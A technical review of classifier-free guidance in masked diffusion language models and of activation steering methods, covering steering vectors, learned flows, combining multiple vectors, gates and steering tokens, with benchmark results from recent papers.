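Some language models generate text by diffusion instead of from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) traces the first guidance rules for such discrete models to 2024. The usual rule weights log-probabilities as before. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) notes that normalising the result is easy for one token, because one can sum over the whole vocabulary, but requires additional methods for a full sequence.

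*Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) describes a similar problem in masked diffusion models that must obey a hard constraint on the text. Even if every step samples exactly from the permitted completions, the finished texts do not follow the correct distribution. The paper corrects this with sequential Monte Carlo, and for one broad class of constraints it gets the exact weights from sums the sampler has already computed.

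Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, tested when guidance helps in LLaDA-Instruct, a masked diffusion model. They used 13 types of constraint, such as including certain keywords or avoiding commas, with 200 prompts each and $\gamma = 3$. Within every type, some prompts succeeded without guidance, some needed it, some did worse with it and some failed either way.

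Their theory explains why guidance can hurt. For each possible next state of the text, let $\delta$ be the guidance difference and $q$ the probability that the unguided model would go on to meet the constraint. When a small amount of guidance is added to one step, the expected chance of success changes at the rate

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\delta, q),$$

where the covariance is positive if high values of $\delta$ tend to go with high values of $q$. Guidance helps only if the words most distinctive of the prompt are also the ones that lead to success.

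Most of the benefit of guidance came early in generation. Zhou and colleagues estimated, for each prompt, the earliest point at which guidance could safely be switched off. Among prompts with such a point, the median was between 16% and 42% of the way through, depending on the constraint. In the three groups they examined (keywords, length and sentiment), more than half of the text was still blank at the median switch. Switching guidance off partway through lowered the success rate by at most three percentage points for any of the 13 constraint types, and raised it from 66.6% to 70.8% for sentiment.

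The switch also made the text more fluent. In new runs, GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, was 85 with the switch and 123 with guidance throughout.

For images, guidance does the most harm in the early steps, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' text experiments the early steps matter most. These results are compatible because the image experiments measured how well a set of outputs matches the real distribution, while Zhou and colleagues measured whether each text met its constraint. Guiding a step that determines a text's content could help the text meet its constraint and still reduce variety across texts.

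*Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (Buzzard, 2025) measured quality and variety together in a diffusion language model trained to paraphrase questions. The model adds noise to the lists of numbers that represent words. BLEU measures how much an output overlaps with a reference paraphrase. Self-BLEU measures how much five outputs for the same question overlap with one another, so a higher value means less variety.

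| Sampling method | $\gamma$ | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 25.8 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 28.9 | 55.4 |
| Moving predictions to the nearest word at each step | 1 | 34.2 | 78.4 |
| Moving predictions to the nearest word at each step | 3 | 34.8 | 88.6 |

In the last two rows, guidance improved BLEU by only 0.6 points while self-BLEU rose by 10. Buzzard also found that quality falls when guidance is too strong. Near the end of generation, both predictions lie close to the same word, so the difference between them is mostly error, and guidance multiplies that error. Reducing the strength over time raised peak quality. The model received the length of the reference answer, which inflates BLEU, and the test covers only one dataset, but the trade-off has the same form as in images.

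### Adding a vector to the activations

Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. The simplest kind of activation steering adds one more term to this list. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, describe the standard method, contrastive activation addition, which works as follows:

1. Collect examples that show a behaviour, such as cheerful answers, and examples that show its opposite.
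2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the average of the second set from the average of the first to get the steering vector $v$.
4. During generation, replace the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

At the last layer, one can work out exactly what this does. The model turns its final activation $h$ into probabilities by comparing it with a fixed list of numbers $u_w$ for each token $w$:

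$$p(w \mid x_{<i}) \propto e^{u_w \cdot h}.$$

Models usually rescale $h$ just before this comparison. Leaving that aside, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ gives

$$p_{\text{steered}}(w \mid x_{<i}) \propto p(w \mid x_{<i})\;e^{\alpha\,u_w \cdot v}.$$

The last factor does not depend on the text, so steering at the last layer multiplies a given token's probability by the same number in every context, before normalising.

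Guidance has a very similar form. *OGLS-SD* (2026) writes contrastive steering of a language model as

$$p_\gamma(w \mid x_{<i}) \propto p(w \mid x_{<i})\left(\frac{p^+(w \mid x_{<i})}{p^-(w \mid x_{<i})}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are predictions under a positive and a negative condition, and the ordinary prediction is the anchor. If $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the final activations under the two conditions, the logarithm of the ratio is $u_w \cdot (h^+ - h^-)$ plus a constant. This kind of guidance is thus the same as adding $\gamma(h^+ - h^-)$ to the last activation, with a new difference at every token.

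A steering vector replaces that current difference with its average over the examples. In terms of probabilities, the fixed factor is the geometric mean of $p^+/p^-$ over the examples, raised to the power $\alpha$. In Bayesian terms, the ratio $p^+/p^-$ measures how strongly a word supports the positive condition over the negative one. Guidance recalculates this evidence at each position in the text, while the vector applies the same average everywhere.

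Suppose a cheerfulness vector $v$ has $u_w \cdot v = 2$ for the word "great" and 0 for every other word. The table shows the probability of "great" in two contexts, one where it is a natural continuation and one where it hardly fits.

| $\alpha$ | Factor | Where it had 10% | Where it had 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 403 | 98% | 29% |

The word becomes more common where it makes sense at $\alpha = 1$, but at $\alpha = 3$ it also appears in almost a third of the places where it doesn't make sense. If the positive and negative prompts gave the same prediction at one of those places, guidance would not change that prediction.

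As the steering strength becomes very high, the preceding text affects the model's predictions less and less, and the output becomes repetitive. Without the final rescaling, all the probability moves to the token with the largest $u_w \cdot v$. With the rescaling, $h + \alpha v$ points in almost the same direction whatever $h$ is, so the model predicts nearly the same distribution at every position.

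A last-layer vector suggests a target distribution over whole texts, proportional to $p(x)\,e^{\alpha \sum_i u_{x_i} \cdot v}$, which favours texts with more of the words that the vector promotes. Sampling token by token does not produce this distribution either, because the normaliser at each step depends on the text so far. Even the exact target would only favour certain words, and word choice is a rough proxy for a behaviour such as cheerfulness.

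### Why earlier layers are different

People usually steer at an earlier layer, where the rest of the network processes the added vector before it affects the probabilities. For a small $\alpha$, the effect is

$$\log p_{\text{steered}}(w \mid x_{<i}) \approx \log p(w \mid x_{<i}) + \alpha\,[J v]_w + \text{constant},$$

where $J$ describes how each token's score responds to a small change in the activation. Since $J$ depends on the text so far, the factor for each token is no longer fixed. This may help, because later layers can turn a general push toward cheerfulness into words that suit the sentence.

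The approximation fails for large $\alpha$ because the layers above are not linear, so $J$ changes as the activation moves. It also leaves out the effect of earlier tokens, whose activations influence each new token through the attention layers. If those activations contain the vector too, its influence can build up as the text gets longer.

A prompt acts more broadly than a steering vector. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) compares how far each method moves the activations at each layer. Prompts changed the activations from the early layers onward, and the change compounded through the network, while a steering vector acted locally at the layer where it was added. Guidance keeps the prompt's broad effect because its two predictions come from complete runs of the model, each with its own prompt.

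### Strength, fluency and reliability

The largest comparison of steering methods is AxBench, a benchmark with thousands of concepts described in words. The steered model has to follow an instruction while bringing one of these concepts into its answer. A language model then gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any of them is low.

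Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, collect results from AxBench and later research for two sizes of the model Gemma 2.

| Method | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| One vector from the difference in averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained edit that depends on the activation | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| HyperSteer, a network that makes a vector from a description | 0.742 | 1.091 |

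On AxBench, steering with a single vector did far worse than prompting. Increasing the vector's strength made the output express more of the concept but steadily reduced instruction following and fluency, and overall quality collapsed at high strengths. A poor choice of strength is unlikely to explain the low scores, because AxBench tunes the strength separately for each concept. Many of these concepts are narrow, though, and a vector may work better for a broad trait.

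Shi and colleagues test broader behaviour using persona vectors, which represent character traits, for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. A language model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the result is the average trait score over only those answers with a coherence score above 40. This keeps nonsense from counting as success, but a method that made most answers incoherent could still score well on the rest, so one also needs to know how many answers passed.

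Neither test measures a trade-off between fidelity and diversity, because neither measures how much the answers to one prompt differ. AxBench measures losses of quality, and the persona test filters out such losses. The example with "great" shows why variety can't be inferred from fluency. At $\alpha = 3$, steering makes the next word more predictable at the first position and less predictable at the second, though the result may read badly at both. Measuring the trade-off would require many answers to each prompt at several strengths, as in the tests of guidance by Sanchez and colleagues and by Buzzard.

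Guidance has an advantage in comparisons with prompting because it starts from the prompted model and amplifies the prompt's effect, whereas in the AxBench comparison the activation vector has to replace the prompt. However, the vector adds almost no computation, while guidance requires a second pass for every token. Dong and colleagues add that activation steering lacks standard tools, requires access to the model's internals and may not generalise well. Their own method requires the scores for every token, so they too could test only models with public weights.

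### Flows over activations

A fixed vector moves every activation in the same direction by the same amount. Two methods from 2026 replace it with a learned flow, a rule that moves an activation in small steps, each of which can go in a different direction.

Jin and colleagues call their version FLAS. A small network receives the current activation $h$, the time $t$ and a description of the concept $c$, and outputs a velocity $v_\theta(h, t, c)$. The sampler follows it from time 0 to time $T$ in three steps:

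$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{3}\,v_\theta\!\left(h_k, \tfrac{kT}{3}, c\right).$$

The total time $T$ sets the steering strength. If the velocity depended only on the concept, the result would be an ordinary steering vector with $\alpha = T$. Training uses texts that show each concept and adjusts the flow so that the steered language model predicts those texts well. It also varies $T$ at random so that the flow works at different strengths.

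With the same $T$ for every concept, FLAS scored 1.025 and 1.185 on AxBench for the smaller and larger Gemma models. On unseen concepts, it scored 1.015 and 1.113, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. The gain over prompting is clear for the smaller model, but the lead of 0.022 on the larger model is too small to be meaningful, given that the confidence interval for the 1.015 extends almost 0.05 on either side. FLAS also kept its instruction-following and fluency scores high at steering strengths where the older methods' scores collapsed.

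Jin and colleagues attribute the improvement to paths that curve and differ between tokens, and their tests partly support this. Using one step instead of three lowered the score on new concepts from 1.015 to 0.837, and preventing the flow from using information from other tokens lowered it to 0.969. But the one-step version still scored far above the single vector's 0.178, so most of the gap must come from something else. One likely cause is the training, which used 16,000 concepts and rewarded good text directly. With fewer than about 2,000 training concepts, FLAS did not beat prompting.

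FLAS resembles a diffusion sampler in form, but it starts from an existing activation instead of noise, and its training doesn't define a distribution of activations. Shi and colleagues' UniSteer is closer to an image model because it learns to turn Gaussian noise into activations typical of a description such as "Be helpful".

To edit an activation, UniSteer first runs this process partly backward under a description of the current behaviour, which makes the activation noisier. It then runs the process forward under a description of the desired behaviour. The edit strength $\lambda$ sets how far back it goes. The same model can classify activations by comparing its errors under several descriptions, much as diffusion classifiers do for images.

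This gives activation steering a target that researchers could check, the distribution of activations under the desired description. Even a perfect flow is guaranteed to reach it only at $\lambda = 1$, when the edit goes all the way back to noise. At lower strengths, the partly noisy activations still follow the distribution for the old description, but the forward flow is meant to start from the distribution for the new one. A smaller edit therefore keeps more of the original but may miss the target. Even matching the activations at selected layers wouldn't guarantee the right distribution of texts.

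Shi and colleagues tested UniSteer on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and report that it had the highest trait scores on the persona test for all three. They trained UniSteer on data from about 270,000 examples, while the simple steering vectors for this test came from 512 examples. Some of UniSteer's advantage may therefore come from the additional data.

### Activation steering inside image models

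Diffusion models have activations too, so one can add a steering vector to them and compare it directly with guidance. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, add steering vectors to FLUX.1, mainly to remove unwanted content. They run the model on pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", average the differences between the activations and subtract that average during generation. Twenty pairs were enough when the target was an object.

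They steer the part of the network that processes the prompt's words, adding the vector to a block's complete output. For a single pair of prompts, adding the difference between their activations at this point turns one activation into the other exactly. Changing only what the block adds to its input would leave the difference between the inputs uncorrected. When the vector is an average over many pairs, the match is approximate.

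In SHIFT, a vector computed at the first denoising step worked about as well as a separate vector for every step. Guidance differences, by contrast, can change greatly in size as the noise falls. This is probably because SHIFT changes the model's representation of the prompt, which stays much the same during generation, while guidance changes the prediction about the image. SHIFT is therefore closer to editing the prompt than to tilting a distribution.

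The strength of the push depends on how similar the prompt is to the unwanted concept, and on a classifier that uses the activations to estimate the probability $p$ that the concept is still present. The classifier's part of the strength is essentially $p/(1-p)$, up to a maximum. Koulischer and colleagues derived the same factor for dynamic negative guidance. Their derivation no longer applies here because the factor multiplies a fixed direction, but the factor has the same practical purpose of reducing the push when there is nothing to remove.

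On FLUX.1-schnell, a distilled model that needs only four steps, SHIFT reduced the number of nude body parts found by a detector from 612 to 105 over 4,703 difficult prompts. FID and CLIP scores on ordinary prompts hardly changed. Stronger steering removed more nudity but worsened both scores. The result is useful because methods based on negative guidance are hard to apply to this model, which runs at a fixed guidance strength. Vectors from FLUX.1-schnell also worked in the slower FLUX.1-dev without being recomputed.

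*SteeringDiffusion* (Wu and Summa, 2026) uses learned steering to add an artistic style. A small network turns the prompt into a short code, which rescales and shifts the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5, mostly in the late denoising steps. A single number, $s$, sets the strength, and $s = 0$ leaves the model unchanged.

For the Art Nouveau style, the table shows how similar each image remained to its unsteered version and how much closer it moved to examples of the style. Both measures use CLIP.

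| $s$ | Similarity to the unsteered image | Shift toward the style |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 | 0.931 | 0.024 |
| 1.5 | 0.867 | 0.045 |

All four styles tested showed the same steady loss of content as style increased. This differs from the trade-off between fidelity and diversity. Each comparison is between a steered image and its unsteered version, so it doesn't measure whether the images as a set became more varied while keeping their own content or drifted toward one standard composition. SHIFT's FID scores do compare whole sets of images, but FID combines quality and variety in one number, so the scores can't separate the two either.

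### Correspondences and differences

The table compares the basic version of each method.

| | Guidance in a diffusion model | Guidance on tokens | One steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The noise prediction | The next-token log-probabilities | The activations at a chosen layer |
| Difference it uses | Between predictions for the current noisy sample | Between predictions for the current text | Between averages over examples, then fixed |
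| Setting with no added steering | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\alpha = 0$ |
| Extra work at each step | A second pass | A second pass | One addition |
| Target that the formula suggests | The tilted distribution of finished images | The tilted distribution of whole texts | More of the favoured words at the last layer; no simple formula at earlier ones |
| Why exact predictions still miss it | Tilting comes after adding noise | Normalising comes at every token | The same as for tokens at the last layer |
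| Effect where the two conditions agree | None | None | The vector still acts |
| Measured cost of high strength | Less variety, then distorted images | Less variety, then worse answers | Weaker instruction following and fluency; variety not measured |

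## Using several steering vectors at once

Someone who wants answers that are both short and in German could build a steering vector for each property and add the two together. With $v_k$ for the vector of property $k$ and $\alpha_k$ for its strength, the simplest rule changes the activation at one layer to

$$h' = h + \sum_k \alpha_k v_k.$$

The conjunction rule for diffusion models is also a weighted sum, with a score difference for each condition in place of each steering vector. But a diffusion sampler recomputes the score differences at every step, so when the image already meets one condition, most of the guidance comes from the others. A steering vector, by contrast, stays the same at every token, whatever other vectors are in use.

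### How vectors overlap

Vectors interfere with one another when they point in similar or opposite directions. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they are opposite.

If two steering vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.8, adding the first moves the activation by 1 along its own direction and by 0.8 along the second's. Adding both at strength 1 moves the activation by 1.8 along each direction, nearly twice the intended amount. If the cosine similarity is −0.8, the activation moves by only 0.2 along each direction, because each vector cancels most of the other's effect.

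One can compensate by changing the strengths, but this works much better for similar vectors than for opposing ones.

| Cosine | Movement along each at strength 1 | Strength needed to move 1 along each | Length of the total push at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.56 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 3.16 |

The opposing pair needs a total push three times as long as the similar pair's, and long pushes tend to make text incoherent.

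Real vectors usually overlap less than this, but still enough to matter. For Llama-3.2-3B, *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.46 between the vectors for casual and empathetic tones, and −0.45 between those for concise and expert tones. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports cosines from −0.55 to 0.68 among vectors for the Big Five personality traits. Vectors can also differ in length. *ORBIT* reports that at one layer some were up to 2.8 times as long as others, so the longest would dominate a plain sum.

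### Adding vectors at one layer or several

An early test gave mixed results. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) built vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, including wealth-seeking and myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). They measured how often the model chose the answer that matched the behaviour in two-option questions.

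They first merged all five vectors into one, trying sums and averages, with and without individually tuned strengths. Only myopia still showed a substantial effect in the intended direction. Some of the merged vectors made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

Adding each vector at a different layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Myopia and wealth-seeking responded about as well as they did to single vectors. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and unreliably. Political sycophancy, the fifth behaviour, had hardly responded even when its vector was used alone. At moderate steering strength, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

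Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that adding steering vectors had seemed unreliable partly because researchers had not chosen the layer and strength carefully for each property. In four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, they tried four layers and five strengths for each vector on its own, then kept the chosen settings when they combined vectors.

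In Llama-3.1-8B, the language vector worked best at layer 6 with strength 4, and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best settings were layer 10 with strength 40 for language and layer 22 with strength 60 for conciseness. The strengths aren't comparable between the two model families because their activations differ in scale. Language steering at the latest layer tested failed almost completely at every strength.

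The score for a combination was the harmonic mean of three measures: the share of answers in the requested language, the reduction in length, and relevance to the question. By this score, steering for language and conciseness together generally did worse than asking for both in the prompt. Results varied widely between languages. Llama-3.1-8B did worst of the four models and Qwen2.5-14B did best.

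The score can miss serious flaws, as it did in one answer that Kang and colleagues list as a success. The question was how vaccinations protect individuals and communities, and what herd immunity is. The steered answer was in German and about ten words long, but it had two grammatical errors and didn't mention herd immunity.

Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors may need to be nearly orthogonal to combine well. The cosine between the language and conciseness vectors was close to zero in most layers but slightly positive in late ones, especially for languages that the model splits into more tokens. Another pair stayed closer to orthogonal and combined more reliably. Kang and colleagues call this preliminary support for the conjecture, but it is weak. In Llama-3.1-8B, they added the vectors at layers 6 and 14 of 32, so overlap in the late layers explains the difference only indirectly,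 at best. Conciseness may also be a harder property to combine.

### Making vectors orthogonal

A direct test is to remove the overlap between the vectors and see whether the combination improves. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) ran this test on pairs of writing styles, such as a formal tone with rhetorical questions. When two vectors belonged at the same layer, they removed the second vector's component along the first. A language model scored each style from 0 to 100, and the table shows the average change in score relative to using one vector alone.

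| Way of combining two vectors | Qwen2.5-7B: change in style score | Coherence | Llama-3.1-8B: change in style score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised, then summed | −28.5 | 37 | −15.7 | 56 |
| Each at its own layer | −26.6 | 41 | −18.9 | 48 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 48 | −19.9 | 65 |
| Average of equal-length vectors at layer 20 | −20.1 | 76 | −22.7 | 88 |

Every method lost much of the style, and one style often dominated the other. With four vectors, most methods showed either no trace of the requested styles or the opposite styles. The low coherence in the first two rows may come from how Subbiah and colleagues set the strengths. They tuned each vector alone for as much style as possible while keeping coherence at 75 or more, so adding a second vector at full strength could easily push coherence below 75.

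Subtracting the overlap can also make the result worse when vectors oppose each other. In the example with a cosine of −0.8, the adjusted second vector is $v_2 + 0.8v_1$. Adding it to the first vector moves the activation by 1 along the first direction but by −0.44 along the second, whereas plain addition moves it by 0.2 along the second.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, combine orthogonalising with another change. Instead of pushing the activation by a fixed amount, they set its level along the steering direction:

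$$h' = h + \bigl[u \cdot (t - h)\bigr]\,u,$$

where $u$ is the direction, with length 1, and $t$ is a point at the desired level. An activation already at that level doesn't move. With overlapping vectors, however, setting the second trait disturbs the first, so the order matters. They remove this dependence by describing the activation with one coordinate per trait and setting all the coordinates together.

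The experiment tested five pairs of traits with cosines from 0.62 to 0.87 in Llama 2 7B Chat. It measured how much the score for one trait varies as the strength of the other changes, so lower values are better.

| Method | Sensitivity to the other trait |
|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.51 |
| Setting levels, with the measured trait first | 0.98 |
| Setting levels, with the measured trait second | 0.36 |
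| Setting levels in separate coordinates, in either order | 0.83 |

Setting a level accounts for most of the improvement, since it helps in both orders even without the new coordinates. The coordinates mainly make the order irrelevant.

The same experiment shows that nearly orthogonal vectors can interfere. Under plain addition, the sensitivity of wealth-seeking was 0.78 when the other trait was desire for power (cosine 0.73) and 0.57 when it was myopia (cosine 0.03). If interference came only from overlap, the second figure would be close to zero. The test used strengths up to twice the useful range, which may explain part of the interference.

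Some overlap between steering vectors may come from the traits themselves. *PERSONA* (2026) finds that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point in similar directions, probably because texts often describe anxious people as less attentive. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports that forcing all its trait vectors to be orthogonal substantially weakened steering. Ogasawara and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to make a model warmer but less sycophantic. Reducing sycophancy alone cut the share of warm answers from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding the warmth vector raised it only to 30.0%, and their own method raised it to 43.0%. Few of their training examples were warm without being sycophantic.

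Cosine similarity is therefore a rough guide to which vectors will combine well. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) calls it "useful but insufficient", because similar traits can still weaken each other and a model's default behaviour can overwhelm a dissimilar trait. The paper recommends testing pairs directly.

### Learned tokens for behaviours

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, leave the activations alone and change the input. A steering token is a learned list of numbers that takes the place of a word at the end of the prompt. The language model's own weights stay fixed, and training has two stages:

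1. For each behaviour, such as "answer in Spanish", adjust one token until the model's predictions match those it makes when it reads the written instruction.
2. Freeze these tokens and train one more, a composition token that goes between two behaviours, to match the predictions the model makes with both instructions.

The experiments used 15 behaviours that a program can check, covering language, length, capitalisation and number of sentences. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied every requirement in combinations that were not used to train the composition token.

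| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Steering tokens without the composition token | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Steering tokens with the composition token | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Steering tokens and written instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The poor result for steering vectors may partly reflect problems other than combination. Radevski and colleagues note that vectors already do far worse than instructions on single behaviours of this kind, and the combined vectors produced broken text, with an average quality of 1.1 out of 5. An exact word count is also unusually hard to achieve with a fixed vector. Comparing the second and fourth rows is more informative because both use the same behaviour tokens. Learning how to combine those tokens adds 15 to 26 percentage points.

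### Gates that adjust each vector's strength

A different remedy keeps the vectors but lets their strengths vary. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, steer at every layer and compute each vector's strength from the current activation:

$$\alpha_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k.$$

This formula is called a gate. Training adjusts $w_k$ and $b_k$ so that the model predicts example answers with the desired property, while the vectors and the model stay fixed. A single gate needs only 60 examples and 32 training steps.

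Gates that work separately may not work together, because each gate receives activations that the other vectors have already shifted. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore retrain the gates for each combination with all the vectors active. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) addresses the same problem by accounting for the earlier interventions when training each new vector.

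The main test combined nine languages with 14 behavioural directions, such as formality or humour, in nine models. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are low if any one requirement is not met.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Asking in the prompt | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

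The results in the table improve with each step that takes more account of the other vector. *ORBIT*, which rotates activations toward a combined direction and acts only on tokens that point away from it, scored 48.2 in this test. Ghasemi and colleagues had found it better than addition on their own benchmarks. The constant-strength method used one strength at every layer, so its low score doesn't measure how well addition works with a layer chosen for each property, the approach Kang and colleagues took.

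The vectors in this test had low cosine similarity with one another, but adding them at constant strengths worked poorly. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is how the interventions interact inside the model. Their measurements for Llama-3.1-8B support this. The two gates had the same sign at 71% of the layers and tokens before joint training and at 39% afterwards, when they also acted strongly at the same places far more often. Good combinations therefore came from coordinating the pushes, some of which were away from a requested property, rather than from keeping the two vectors apart.

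A gate makes steering more like diffusion guidance because the push depends on the partly finished output. Setting a trait to a fixed level, as Ogasawara and colleagues do, is the special case $w = -u$ and $b = u \cdot t$. However, a gate can change only the size and sign of a push along a fixed line, while a score difference can also change direction. The closest parallel is dynamic negative guidance, which strengthens its push when the unwanted content is likely to be present. It derives its scaling factor from a formula for the distribution it should produce, whereas a gate learns its factor from example answers. Unlike the conjunction rule, the best gates also need training for each new combination.

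### Orthogonal vectors and separate features

In diffusion models, conditions combine correctly if each one controls its own features and leaves the rest as they are in the base distribution. Orthogonal steering vectors might meet the same requirement, but this is an inference from the similar geometry. Neither Kang and colleagues nor the researchers who developed the diffusion theory tested it.

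Orthogonality between steering vectors parallels the diffusion condition only for the activation at the layer where one adds the vectors. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are orthogonal, adding $v_1$ doesn't change that activation's position along $v_2$. But the diffusion condition applies to the distribution of outputs, and orthogonal vectors can still affect the same words.

The simplest example is at the last layer. Suppose that $v_1 = (1, 0)$ stands for cheerfulness and $v_2 = (0, 1)$ for warmth, and that the model scores the word "great" by taking the dot product of the activation with $(2, 2)$. If neither vector affects other words, each one alone raises "great" from 10% to 45%, as the single cheerfulness vector did in the earlier example. Both together raise it to 86%. The text then overuses "great" because the word suits both traits, even though the vectors are orthogonal.

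When two vectors are added at earlier layers, the rest of the network can mix their effects in more complicated ways. The closer equivalent of separate features would be a pair of vectors whose effects on the finished text don't depend on each other. The sensitivity measured by Ogasawara and colleagues partly tests this, and their nearly orthogonal pair failed the test under plain addition.

### No stated target to check against

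With diffusion models, the combining formula defines a target distribution, so researchers can tell whether poor samples come from a poor target or from a sampler that misses a good one. Activation steering usually has no such target. Ghasemi and colleagues want outputs that "simultaneously reflect all K attributes while remaining fluent and coherent". This describes a good answer but doesn't define how varied the answers should be or how much of the model's ordinary behaviour should remain. When vectors are added before the last layer, there is also no simple formula for the distribution that their sum suggests. So if two vectors together produce poor text, researchers can't tell whether applying them more accurately would help.

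The model's own predictions under a written prompt could serve as a target. Radevski and colleagues train their tokens to match these predictions, so they have a distribution to check against. Gurgurov and colleagues use the prompted model only as a reference. By their measure, predictions in the last five layers were closer to the prompted model's with jointly trained gates (a divergence of 6.0) than with constant strengths (9.0).

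Users arguably need behavioural tests rather than a target distribution. Someone who asks for a short answer in German can check its language and length, and has no reason to care whether the answer came from a particular product of probabilities. A stated target can also fall short of the behaviour people want. The steering tokens satisfied 76.9% of the unseen pairs, but would have satisfied only 71.8%, the same as written instructions, if they had matched their target exactly.

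The reply is convincing for requirements that a program can check, but a behavioural test covers only what its designers thought to measure. Gurgurov and colleagues also gave two of their models four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with two jointly trained gates and 41.6% with two vectors at constant strengths. Scores for language and style alone would not have revealed how much accuracy fell. They generated every answer deterministically, so their results can't show whether combining vectors makes the possible answers to one prompt more alike.
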